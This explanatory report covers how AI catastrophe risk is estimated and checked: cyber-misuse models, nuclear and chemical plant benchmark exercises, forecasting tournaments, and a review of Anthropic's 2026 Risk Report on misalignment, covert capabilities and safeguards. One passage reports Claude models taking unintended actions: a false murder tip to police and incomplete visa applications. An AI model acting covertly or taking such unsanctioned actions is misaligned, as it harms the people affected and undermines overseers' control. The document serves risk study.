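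Transparency helps outsiders find mistakes, and the appendix reveals two in Murray and colleagues' calculations of 350 and 400 attempts a year. They assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, but their final estimate of the success rate is 6.4%. Using 6.4% in both calculations gives about 550 and 625 attempts, both above the 500 that they treat as a plausible maximum. The second problem could make the results too high. Some of the figures for past successes are per affiliate, but they treat them as per person, although elsewhere they assume that many affiliates are ten-person groups. If a whole group achieves three or four successes a year, the 350 attempts become 35. Fixing these problems takes better data on criminals.

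To check part of their risk model, Murray and colleagues scaled up their estimate of ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. But different inputs could give the same result. For example, halving the chance of success to 3.2% and doubling the number of attempts to 400 would leave income unchanged, but it would change the estimated effect of AI. An AI model that added 4 percentage points to the chance of success would increase the damage by about 60% with the original inputs and by 125% with the alternative ones.

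Numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures don't change, its makers know to review it, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. This advantage shrinks when the predicted range is wide. Almost any yearly loss from $9 million to $1.75 billion would be consistent with SaferAI's estimate for late-2025 AI, and public statistics don't separate out the kind of attack it covers.

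SaferAI compares its work with the first large probabilistic study of American nuclear reactors, published in 1975. Critics attacked the study's estimates, and the regulator partly rejected them four years later, but reviewers could dispute its assumptions one at a time because they were written down. Few AI risk models are public enough for that. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers build self-spreading, data-destroying programs like WannaCry and NotPetya, and notes that few published models connect hacking ability to harm. For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues cite work by Righetti and Halstead that estimates, for example, how much the risk of a man-made epidemic would grow if AI enabled an extra 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza.

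A more transparent method may also be less accurate. The same commenter suggested showing experts the AI model and asking them directly to estimate the yearly damage, much as forecasting panels do, because experts would then allow for things that a fixed formula leaves out. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when they answer a single broad question, they may be imagining different attacks without anyone noticing. It cited older research in favour of breaking a question into parts, but had not compared the two methods on AI risk. An outsider can inspect a chain of narrow answers much more easily than one overall judgement. If a regulator fixed the disputed inputs for everyone, two developers with the same test results would also get the same estimate, even if those inputs were wrong.

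## How far apart are expert teams when they assess the same plant?

SaferAI compares its cyber models with nuclear risk studies, and nuclear engineers have had decades to find out how consistent such studies are. They had several expert teams assess the same plant separately, then compared the answers. Chemical engineers later did the same.

### How engineers build an estimate for a plant

Engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by combining the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Many draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works down to the failures that could cause it.

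Suppose the accident is an overflowing ammonia tank (all the numbers here are invented). The tank overflows only if three things go wrong together. The level gauge must fail during filling, which happens about once in ten years. The operator must fail to stop the pump, either because the alarm is broken (1%) or because the operator doesn't react to it (4%), which makes about 5%. And the automatic shut-off valve must stick, which it does 2% of the time. The estimate is

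0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 a year.

The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If the alarm and the valve depend on the same sensor, a broken sensor disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the sensor is broken 0.5% of the time, this adds 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year and makes the total about six times as high. A team that missed the shared sensor would underestimate the total by that factor even with perfect data on every other part. The 4% for the operator is also uncertain, because nobody can test a person thousands of times as a manufacturer tests valves. The field that estimates such figures is called human reliability analysis.

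In a benchmark exercise, organisers ask several teams to assess the same plant separately, using the same documents. This tests whether a second team would reach the same conclusion as the first.

### The nuclear exercises

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy ran four such exercises on nuclear plants. They covered system reliability, common-cause failure, human reliability and the sequences of events that lead to an accident (Poucet, 1991, *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*).

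An early exercise on system reliability showed that the teams were overconfident, because each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. For example, one team might estimate 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of three, and another 1 in 500 with the same margin. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one team has understated its uncertainty.

In the next exercise, ten teams analysed the backup feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), they all worked on the same problems, which involved identifying, modelling and quantifying the shared causes of failure.

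The human reliability exercise was larger, with fifteen teams from eleven countries (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). One task was a routine test in which staff might make a mistake. The other was an emergency in which the plant had lost outside power and the crew had 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level.

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reports that the organisers had to run the routine task three times. In the first phase the teams divided the work into different steps and analysed different mistakes, so their results were hardly comparable. In the second phase the organisers specified two mistakes, including leaving a vent valve open. They also told the teams to use mainly THERP, in which analysts look up error probabilities in tables, and SLIM,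 in which judges rate the conditions that affect performance. The estimates still varied widely. In the third phase the organisers specified a single mistake and supplied the whole analysis except the numbers. This narrowed the spread, but considerable differences remained because teams using THERP chose different tables or different entries in the same table.

How finely a team divided the task also affected its answer. Boring and Joe (2014) note in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* that finer breakdowns led to lower error probabilities, some of them unrealistically low, because the teams didn't allow enough for links between the steps. Suppose a technician leaves a valve open 1 time in 100, and a colleague who checks the work misses the mistake 1 time in 100. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the valve stays open. But if both are following the same confusing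 instruction, the colleague might miss the mistake half the time, and the true chance would be 1 in 200.

The choice of method explains only part of the disagreement, because teams using the same method also differed considerably. Boring and colleagues find this more troubling than the gaps between methods. A law requiring everyone to use one method would therefore leave much of the variation in place. THERP gave the most consistent results from team to team. It also agreed fairly well with SLIM, though partly because some teams had used THERP's numbers to set SLIM's scale.

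### Two exercises on ammonia plants

The Joint Research Centre then organised an exercise on a chemical plant. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes an ammonia site with a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Most of the eleven teams searched the process systematically for faults that could cause a release, while four considered every plausible break in a pipe or component. Boring and colleagues report that the two approaches gave quite different results, and that teams using the same approach also disagreed. Many of the differences came from the input data. Failure rates calculated from fault trees, for instance, differed considerably from rates taken from historical records.

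*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives a much more detailed public account of the later ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. The project's seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, assessed a very similar ammonia plant. They received the same documents and the same answers to their questions, and they visited the site together once. Six teams calculated probabilities, and the seventh counted how many independent failures each accident would require.

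For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ran from 1 in 50 million a year to 1 in 2,500, a ratio of 20,000. The inputs of two teams show how such a gap can arise. The team with the lowest estimate assumed 100 metres of pipe, in use for 20 hours a year, with one rupture per 10 million metre-years:

100 × (20 / 8,760) × 0.0000001 = 0.00000002.

Another team assumed 900 metres, in constant use, with twice the rupture rate:

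900 × 1 × 0.0000002 = 0.00018.

The second result is about 8,000 times the first. Disagreement about how often pipes break accounts for only a factor of two. The rest comes from different figures for the pipe's length and hours of use, which the plant's staff could have settled quickly.

The organisers then set these values for everyone: 10 metres of pipe, 8,000 hours of use a year for some of the pipelines, and fixed numbers of deliveries and tanks in use. The two teams' estimates for the 10-inch pipe then differed by a factor of two. The table compares the highest and lowest of all the estimates, before and after this step, for seven of the eleven accidents.

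| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, first round | Highest ÷ lowest, with common facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

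Lauridsen and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their conclusion that the spread fell to a factor of 10 to 100 for everything except the truck's unloading arm. Across all eleven accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44, but four ratios stayed above 100 and three grew. The ratio for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The improvement for the ship's unloading arm may not be real either. The team with the lowest first estimate assumed 6 cargoes a year and 6.8 failures per million cargoes. Together these give about 41 failures per million years, but the published estimate is 4.1. If someone misplaced a decimal point, the first ratio should have been 580, and the common facts did not narrow it.

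For the accident at the truck's unloading arm, one team considered four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Failure records existed only for the first, so the team guessed how likely the other three were, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Without this team's estimate, the ratio would be 40 instead of 14,000. But trucks do sometimes move while connected, so excluding it would have made the teams look more consistent without necessarily making their estimates more accurate.

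The teams also disagreed about how far a release would spread. For a ruptured ship's tank in unfavourable weather, their estimates of the distance within which the ammonia could kill at least 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. They disagreed partly because the science was incomplete, and their assumptions about how much of the ammonia spilled on water evaporates ranged from 8% to 60%. They also interpreted the same terms differently. For the refrigerated tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanishes and all its contents escape at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold, and one assumed that 40% of the roof would open. When Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty, they gave the definition of the scenario the highest rating.

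Some of the final results varied less than the inputs. The average distance from the plant at which a resident's yearly risk of death falls to 1 in a million ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, a factor of two. But for a risk of 1 in 100,000, it ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. The area where a planner allowed houses would have been very different depending on which team the authority had hired.

### What narrowed the spread

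Shared facts about the plant helped most with pipes, where the teams had similar failure rates but different ideas of what they were assessing. They helped little with unloading arms, where the teams disagreed about the causes of failure and how often each cause occurs. In the second phase of the human reliability exercise, a shared definition of the accident made the results comparable but not similar. A shared model helped further, but the teams still put different numbers into it.

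The only way to remove the remaining variation is to prescribe the numbers as well. Some regulators do this in part. The Dutch prescribe software for chemical sites, and the US nuclear regulator has its own plant models.

### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Two of the ASSURANCE teams gave the same estimate for the ship's unloading arm, 4.8 in 10,000 a year. Both had multiplied 8 ships a year by the same failure rate, 6 in 100,000 per ship. If that rate is ten times too low, so are both estimates, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Two estimates support each other only to the extent that their sources and assumptions are independent.

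Teams can also overlook the same causes of accidents. Boring and Joe argue that nuclear analysts, who usually start from equipment and ask how people might make it fail, tend to miss mistakes that designers, managers and maintenance staff made long before the accident. A review of significant events at American nuclear plants found these latent errors four times as often as errors by the people operating the plant at the time. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, managers continued drilling although they knew of damage to the device meant to seal the well. Several teams using the same type of fault tree could agree closely on a figure that leaves out such decisions.

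Boring and colleagues point out that none of the chemical exercises compared the teams' estimates with real accident data. The Ispra exercise on human reliability didn't check its estimates against real performance either. These exercises therefore can't identify the best team, but they can show that at least some teams must be wrong, because six different frequencies for one accident can't all be right.

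### Comparing predictions with real crews

Estimates of human error are easier to check than estimates of how often a tank will burst, because researchers can watch crews handle an emergency in a simulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA stands for human reliability analysis) summarises a large test of this kind, which the commission supported. Organisations from ten countries took part. Real control-room crews dealt with simulated accidents at the Halden research reactor project in Norway. Analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at particular actions and what would make those actions difficult. The accidents were a burst tube in a steam generator, with nine actions to predict, and a loss of feedwater, with four.

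*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* identifies comparing methods with data, not just with each other, as the main difference from earlier exercises. But crews are scarce and seldom fail, which limits what the data can show. Ten crews would all succeed at an action 99% of the time if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and still 60% of the time if it were 1 in 20, so ten successes wouldn't distinguish a good prediction from one that is fifty times too high. The NRC study therefore compared each prediction with a range of plausible failure rates. It also checked whether analysts had ranked the actions correctly by difficulty and identified the right reasons, and its recommendations include improving this qualitative part.

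Most methods in the Halden study had only one team, so a poor prediction could be due to either the method or the team. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports on a follow-up that used a simulator at an American nuclear plant. The follow-up was meant to confirm and expand on the Halden findings, according to *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014). Some of its nine teams used the same method, so the organisers could separate the effect of the method from that of the team. Suppose two teams using method A predict failure rates of 1% and 10%, and two using method B predict 2% and 12%. The methods' averages are 5.5% and 7%, so nearly all the disagreement is between teams using the same method. Choosing a better method would not help much in that case, but more detailed instructions might.

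### Do teams at least agree on what is most dangerous?

A defender of risk estimates can reply that a plant manager needs to know which accident to prevent first, and rarely needs its exact frequency. Teams may agree on which accident comes first even when their frequency estimates are far apart.

The ASSURANCE results support this. Once the teams had the same facts, all six that calculated probabilities ranked the accident involving the ship's unloading arm as the most likely of the eleven, although their estimates of its probability differed by a factor of 615. Four of the six ranked the accident involving the truck's tank as the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues also found that every team had identified the most important hazards, although their scenarios differed in detail.

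The seventh team ranked the accidents very differently from the others. It rated an accident involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because at least four separate things would have to go wrong. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting safety barriers shows little unless someone also judges how strong each one is. So the teams that agreed on the ranking were those that thought about risk in the same way.

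Comparisons with real performance give mixed results. Boring and colleagues describe a study by Kirwan in which 30 analysts estimated the probability of 30 human errors, nearly all of which had known rates from plants or simulators. About 77% of the analysts gave estimates that correlated significantly with the real rates. However, the tasks were mostly routine maintenance rather than emergency diagnosis. In an experiment by Zimolong, 48 people ran a simulated factory under twelve sets of conditions. The actual error rate was 2.9%, and two formal methods gave close estimates: 3.7% from SLIM and 1.6% or 2.4% from THERP, depending on a setting. But when judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly with the real one (0.38, where 1 would be perfect), perhaps because they were not experts in human reliability. Evidently, an overall estimate can be good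 when the ranking is bad, and the reverse can also happen.

Rankings are also less useful for a trigger than for a maintenance plan, because a risk threshold applies to the absolute number. If a law required extra safeguards for any accident more likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, four of the six teams would have put the ship's unloading arm above the limit and two would have put it below. Teams with very different numbers can still reach the same verdict if the plant is far from the limit. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the ASSURANCE teams' estimates ranged from 20 deaths to 2,000, but the Dutch criterion allowed only 10, so every team that calculated this risk found it too high. (The organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant.)

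### How far the comparison applies to AI

These exercises exaggerate the problem in one respect. Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the first-round spread came from the teams' limited contact with the plant's staff, which would not be a problem in a normal risk assessment. But outsiders who assess an AI model often have limited contact too. An auditor who can't see how many people use a model, or for what, has to guess the equivalent of the pipe's length and hours of use.

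In other respects, AI is harder to assess. The plant stayed the same while analysts studied it, whereas a developer can change a model within weeks. Plant analysts also had handbooks of failure rates from decades of operation, but there are no comparable records of AI-assisted catastrophes. Most inputs to a misuse estimate are therefore more like the truck that moves at the wrong moment than like the pipe.

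Misuse also differs from pipe failure because attackers respond to safeguards. Suppose a system has two weak points, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time at the first and 8% at the second. If attackers chose between them at random, fixing the first would cut the average success rate from 9% to 4%. An attacker who knows both points would switch from the first to the second, so the rate would fall only from 10% to 8%. Two teams could therefore agree on both percentages and still differ by a factor of two about the remaining risk, because they disagree about what attackers know.

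The spreads between estimates for ammonia plants can't be used to predict how far AI risk teams would differ. But the ammonia specialists had failure records, a fixed design and agreed facts, and their estimates still differed by a median factor of 44. Close agreement between AI risk teams would therefore need an explanation. The teams might have found better evidence, or they might have consulted the same few experts.

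In most of these exercises, teams built their own estimates, whereas an auditor might review the developer's. The nearest precedent for that is a later European exercise, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* (Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini, 2007), in which experts from nine countries reviewed one existing analysis of a chemical plant. Reviewing an estimate takes less work than building one, but a reviewer who begins with the developer's list of scenarios can easily overlook any that the developer missed.

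AI researchers could copy the Ispra design by giving several teams the same model, test results and type of attack. The teams would make their estimates first with no further guidance, then with a fixed definition of the harm, and finally with a fixed set of steps. The change in the spread of their estimates from one phase to the next would show how much of the disagreement a regulator could remove by writing clearer definitions. Ten panels like SaferAI's would cost about $100,000, less than a single first-level audit.

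## How far do estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and can they be scored?

Researchers can ask many people for one overall probability and compare the answers, instead of building an estimate step by step as plant engineers do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, has collected such probabilities for AI several times.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible threats. All participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, debated them in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

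Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median answers. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
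| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 6 times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times for 2030. Spread evenly over the eight years to 2030, the 2030 estimates come to about 1 in 2,300 a year for the experts and 1 in 80,000 for the superforecasters. A risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year would fall between them. The forecasts are now out of date, since participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

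In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because they didn't expect to be embarrassed by a result due in 2100. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future.

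The tournament's design may also have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, former participants recall anonymous teammates, hasty notes and replies that took more than a week. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. The experts' median estimate may therefore partly reflect who signed up and stayed.

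The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in...") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but even a much smaller effect could move an estimate across a threshold.

### Risk estimates that depend on a test result

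In a later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) connected risk estimates to capability scores. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI had various capabilities. The experts' median rose to 1.5% when they were asked to assume that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting.

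If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also stopped users from bypassing their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%, five times their stated baseline.

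A later panel gives regulators reason for caution about using such answers to convert a model's score into a risk estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the virology test. The median was again 0.3%, even though they used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak that also counted $1 trillion in damage. The predicted fivefold increase did not appear, although the respondents were mostly different people and so did not necessarily contradict themselves. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

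This panel also forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish all three core tasks, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 16% and 8%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Seeing a measured result may have reduced disagreement that four months of debate had not. However, the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and moving towards the group's view would narrow the range too.

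### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. The experts gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores are

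(0.023 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.84.

A good forecast can score poorly on one question because unlikely things sometimes happen, so researchers average the scores from many questions. They also check calibration, or whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

Neither method works well for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. After a year without a catastrophe, the first has a score of 0.0001 and the second 0.00000001. The lower estimate scores better in every year without a catastrophe, whether or not it is right. If the true risk is 1 in 100, the forecaster whose estimate is a hundred times too low still has about a 60% chance of having the better score after 50 years.

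### Why 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 quiet years

If the risk of catastrophe were exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the probability of *n* years without one would be 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. It therefore takes about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support, at 95% confidence, a claim that the yearly risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000. This follows the statistical rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is roughly 3/*n*.

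The years also have to be comparable and independent. A manufacturer can collect 30,000 such years by running 1,000 identical pumps for 30 years. AI developers replace their models within months, and attackers and defences change too. Observing 100 models for a year wouldn't give 100 independent years either, because the same criminals can choose among all the models. By exact calculation, three years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 63%.

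A single catastrophe could discredit a very low estimate much faster. But a safety trigger is supposed to work before that happens.

The tournament's organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants earn points for predicting other participants' answers. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole, but the top group had only five people. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. An outsider can verify a reciprocal score, but it measures how well a participant knows other people's opinions.

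### What Todd could score

Forecasts of AI capability and company revenue can be checked soon after they are made. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He included his own, which were mostly more optimistic than average.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
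| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First major unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

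Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the same pattern for superforecasters and experts. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%.

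"Almost everyone" may be too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The survey's big error was on Cybench, the hacking test that SaferAI's experts used, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Revenue forecasts didn't all err in one direction either. Todd's own median for leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

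### Does a good record on AI progress carry over?

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has not so far shown whose estimates of AI catastrophe deserve more trust. After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due, the institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. A modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, because luck makes individual accuracy hard to measure with so few questions.

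Overall, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, partly because they had expected faster progress in climate technology as well as in AI. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

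One could still argue that forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities should now raise their estimates of the danger. The superforecasters' answers support this. Among those who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, their median was 1%, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. If such AI arrives earlier than they expected, their estimate should therefore rise.

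In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The superforecasters were among the furthest off on AI progress but the closest on this trial. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Test scores rose faster than expected while some effects in the world did not, so no single correction applies to catastrophe estimates.

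Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best humans, but that AI progress has surprised them too. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

### Near misses and other partial substitutes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses and minor incidents are much more common than catastrophes, so outsiders can learn from them sooner. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure of unintended actions by its models. Claude had given police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder and submitted incomplete visa applications through an American government website.

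The police and the government could confirm that they received these messages. Anyone outside Anthropic would find it much harder to learn how many similar events the company missed. A rise from 20 reported incidents to 40 could mean its models had become more dangerous, or that its staff had searched twice as hard. Regulators in California and New York can compare incident reports from several developers, but rivals see only what becomes public.

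To estimate risk from a count of near misses, someone must also know how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe. With 20 serious near misses a year, the annual risk is 1 in 50 if one in 1,000 escalates, and 1 in 10,000 if one in 200,000 does. No records exist to calculate that rate. Some incidents may not belong in the count. For example, it isn't clear that a bad visa application is a step towards mass death.

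Outsiders can test part of a forecast against intermediate events, such as a first serious attempt at an AI-assisted biological attack. Suppose an estimate of 1 in 10,000 combines a 1 in 10 yearly chance of an attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it succeeds. About 30 comparable years without an attempt would support the first number, but it would take about 3,000 failed attempts to support the second. Outsiders would also need to know about the attempts, which attackers and intelligence agencies usually keep secret.

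Forecasts of trial results are easier to check. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. If someone runs those trials and publishes the data, anyone can score the forecasts.

An outsider can often verify the condition in a conditional forecast, but not the risk attached to it. A contracted auditor could check the virology test score, as could a rival with access to the questions and the model, but nobody could check the 1.5% risk estimate. If the condition never comes true, the forecast can't be scored.

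Alexander adds that a conditional forecast doesn't establish cause. In his example, a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election could be correct because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, experts might expect AI to pass a virology test sooner if developers are racing and neglecting safeguards. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then be due to the neglect. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing.

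An outsider can at least check whether forecasters are consistent. Parry and colleagues' panel said its median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If a trial produces that result, researchers can ask the same people again and see whether they raise their estimates as predicted.

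## What happened when outsiders reviewed one company's threshold and risk claims?

Nobody can score a forecast of AI catastrophe soon after it is made, but a reviewer can read the argument behind it and ask for the evidence. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has done this several times for Anthropic. The most useful case is Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, which covers its models up to 15 July. METR reviewed Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophe was low and its conclusion that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research, a capability threshold in its safety framework.

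### A risk judgement made of words

More than 60 of the report's 186 pages deal with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides it into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere ("pervasive"), unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations ("context-dependent"), and misalignment that somebody builds in on purpose. It then makes an argument of eight claims, judging for most of these types how likely or harmful the misalignment is and whether catastrophic harm would be averted.

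| What Anthropic had to judge | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act harmfully without being noticed? | Unlikely |
| How much harm should one expect from known misalignment? | Low |
| Is there unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment? | Very unlikely |
| How much harm should one expect from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment? | Low |
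| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment? | Likely |
| Would they prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment? | Somewhat likely |
| Has Anthropic considered enough of the ways things could go wrong? | Yes |
| How large is the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment? | Low |

Anthropic gave these likelihoods in words, so two readers can accept everything it wrote and still reach different numbers. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that pervasive misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that safeguards would contain it, the chance that misalignment exists and safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. If another reader takes the same words to mean 5% and 55%, the chance is 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%, or nine times as much.

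Anthropic reached the "very unlikely" in the third row by combining four weaker judgements. It considered its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Two of these led it to rate pervasive misalignment "unlikely", and the other two "somewhat unlikely". Four weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose the odds of misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each independent piece of evidence divides them by three. Four such pieces bring the odds down to 1 to 81. If the four overlap so much that they amount to only two independent pieces, the odds are 1 to 9.

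The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, though Anthropic conceded that the evidence might still support "very low". Without a stated boundary between the two labels, an outsider can't say which is correct. The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier for dangerous requests. The models were no more capable than before, so a capability score would have stayed the same, but the risk estimate had been too low for months without the company knowing.

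### Agreement with the conclusion, but not the argument

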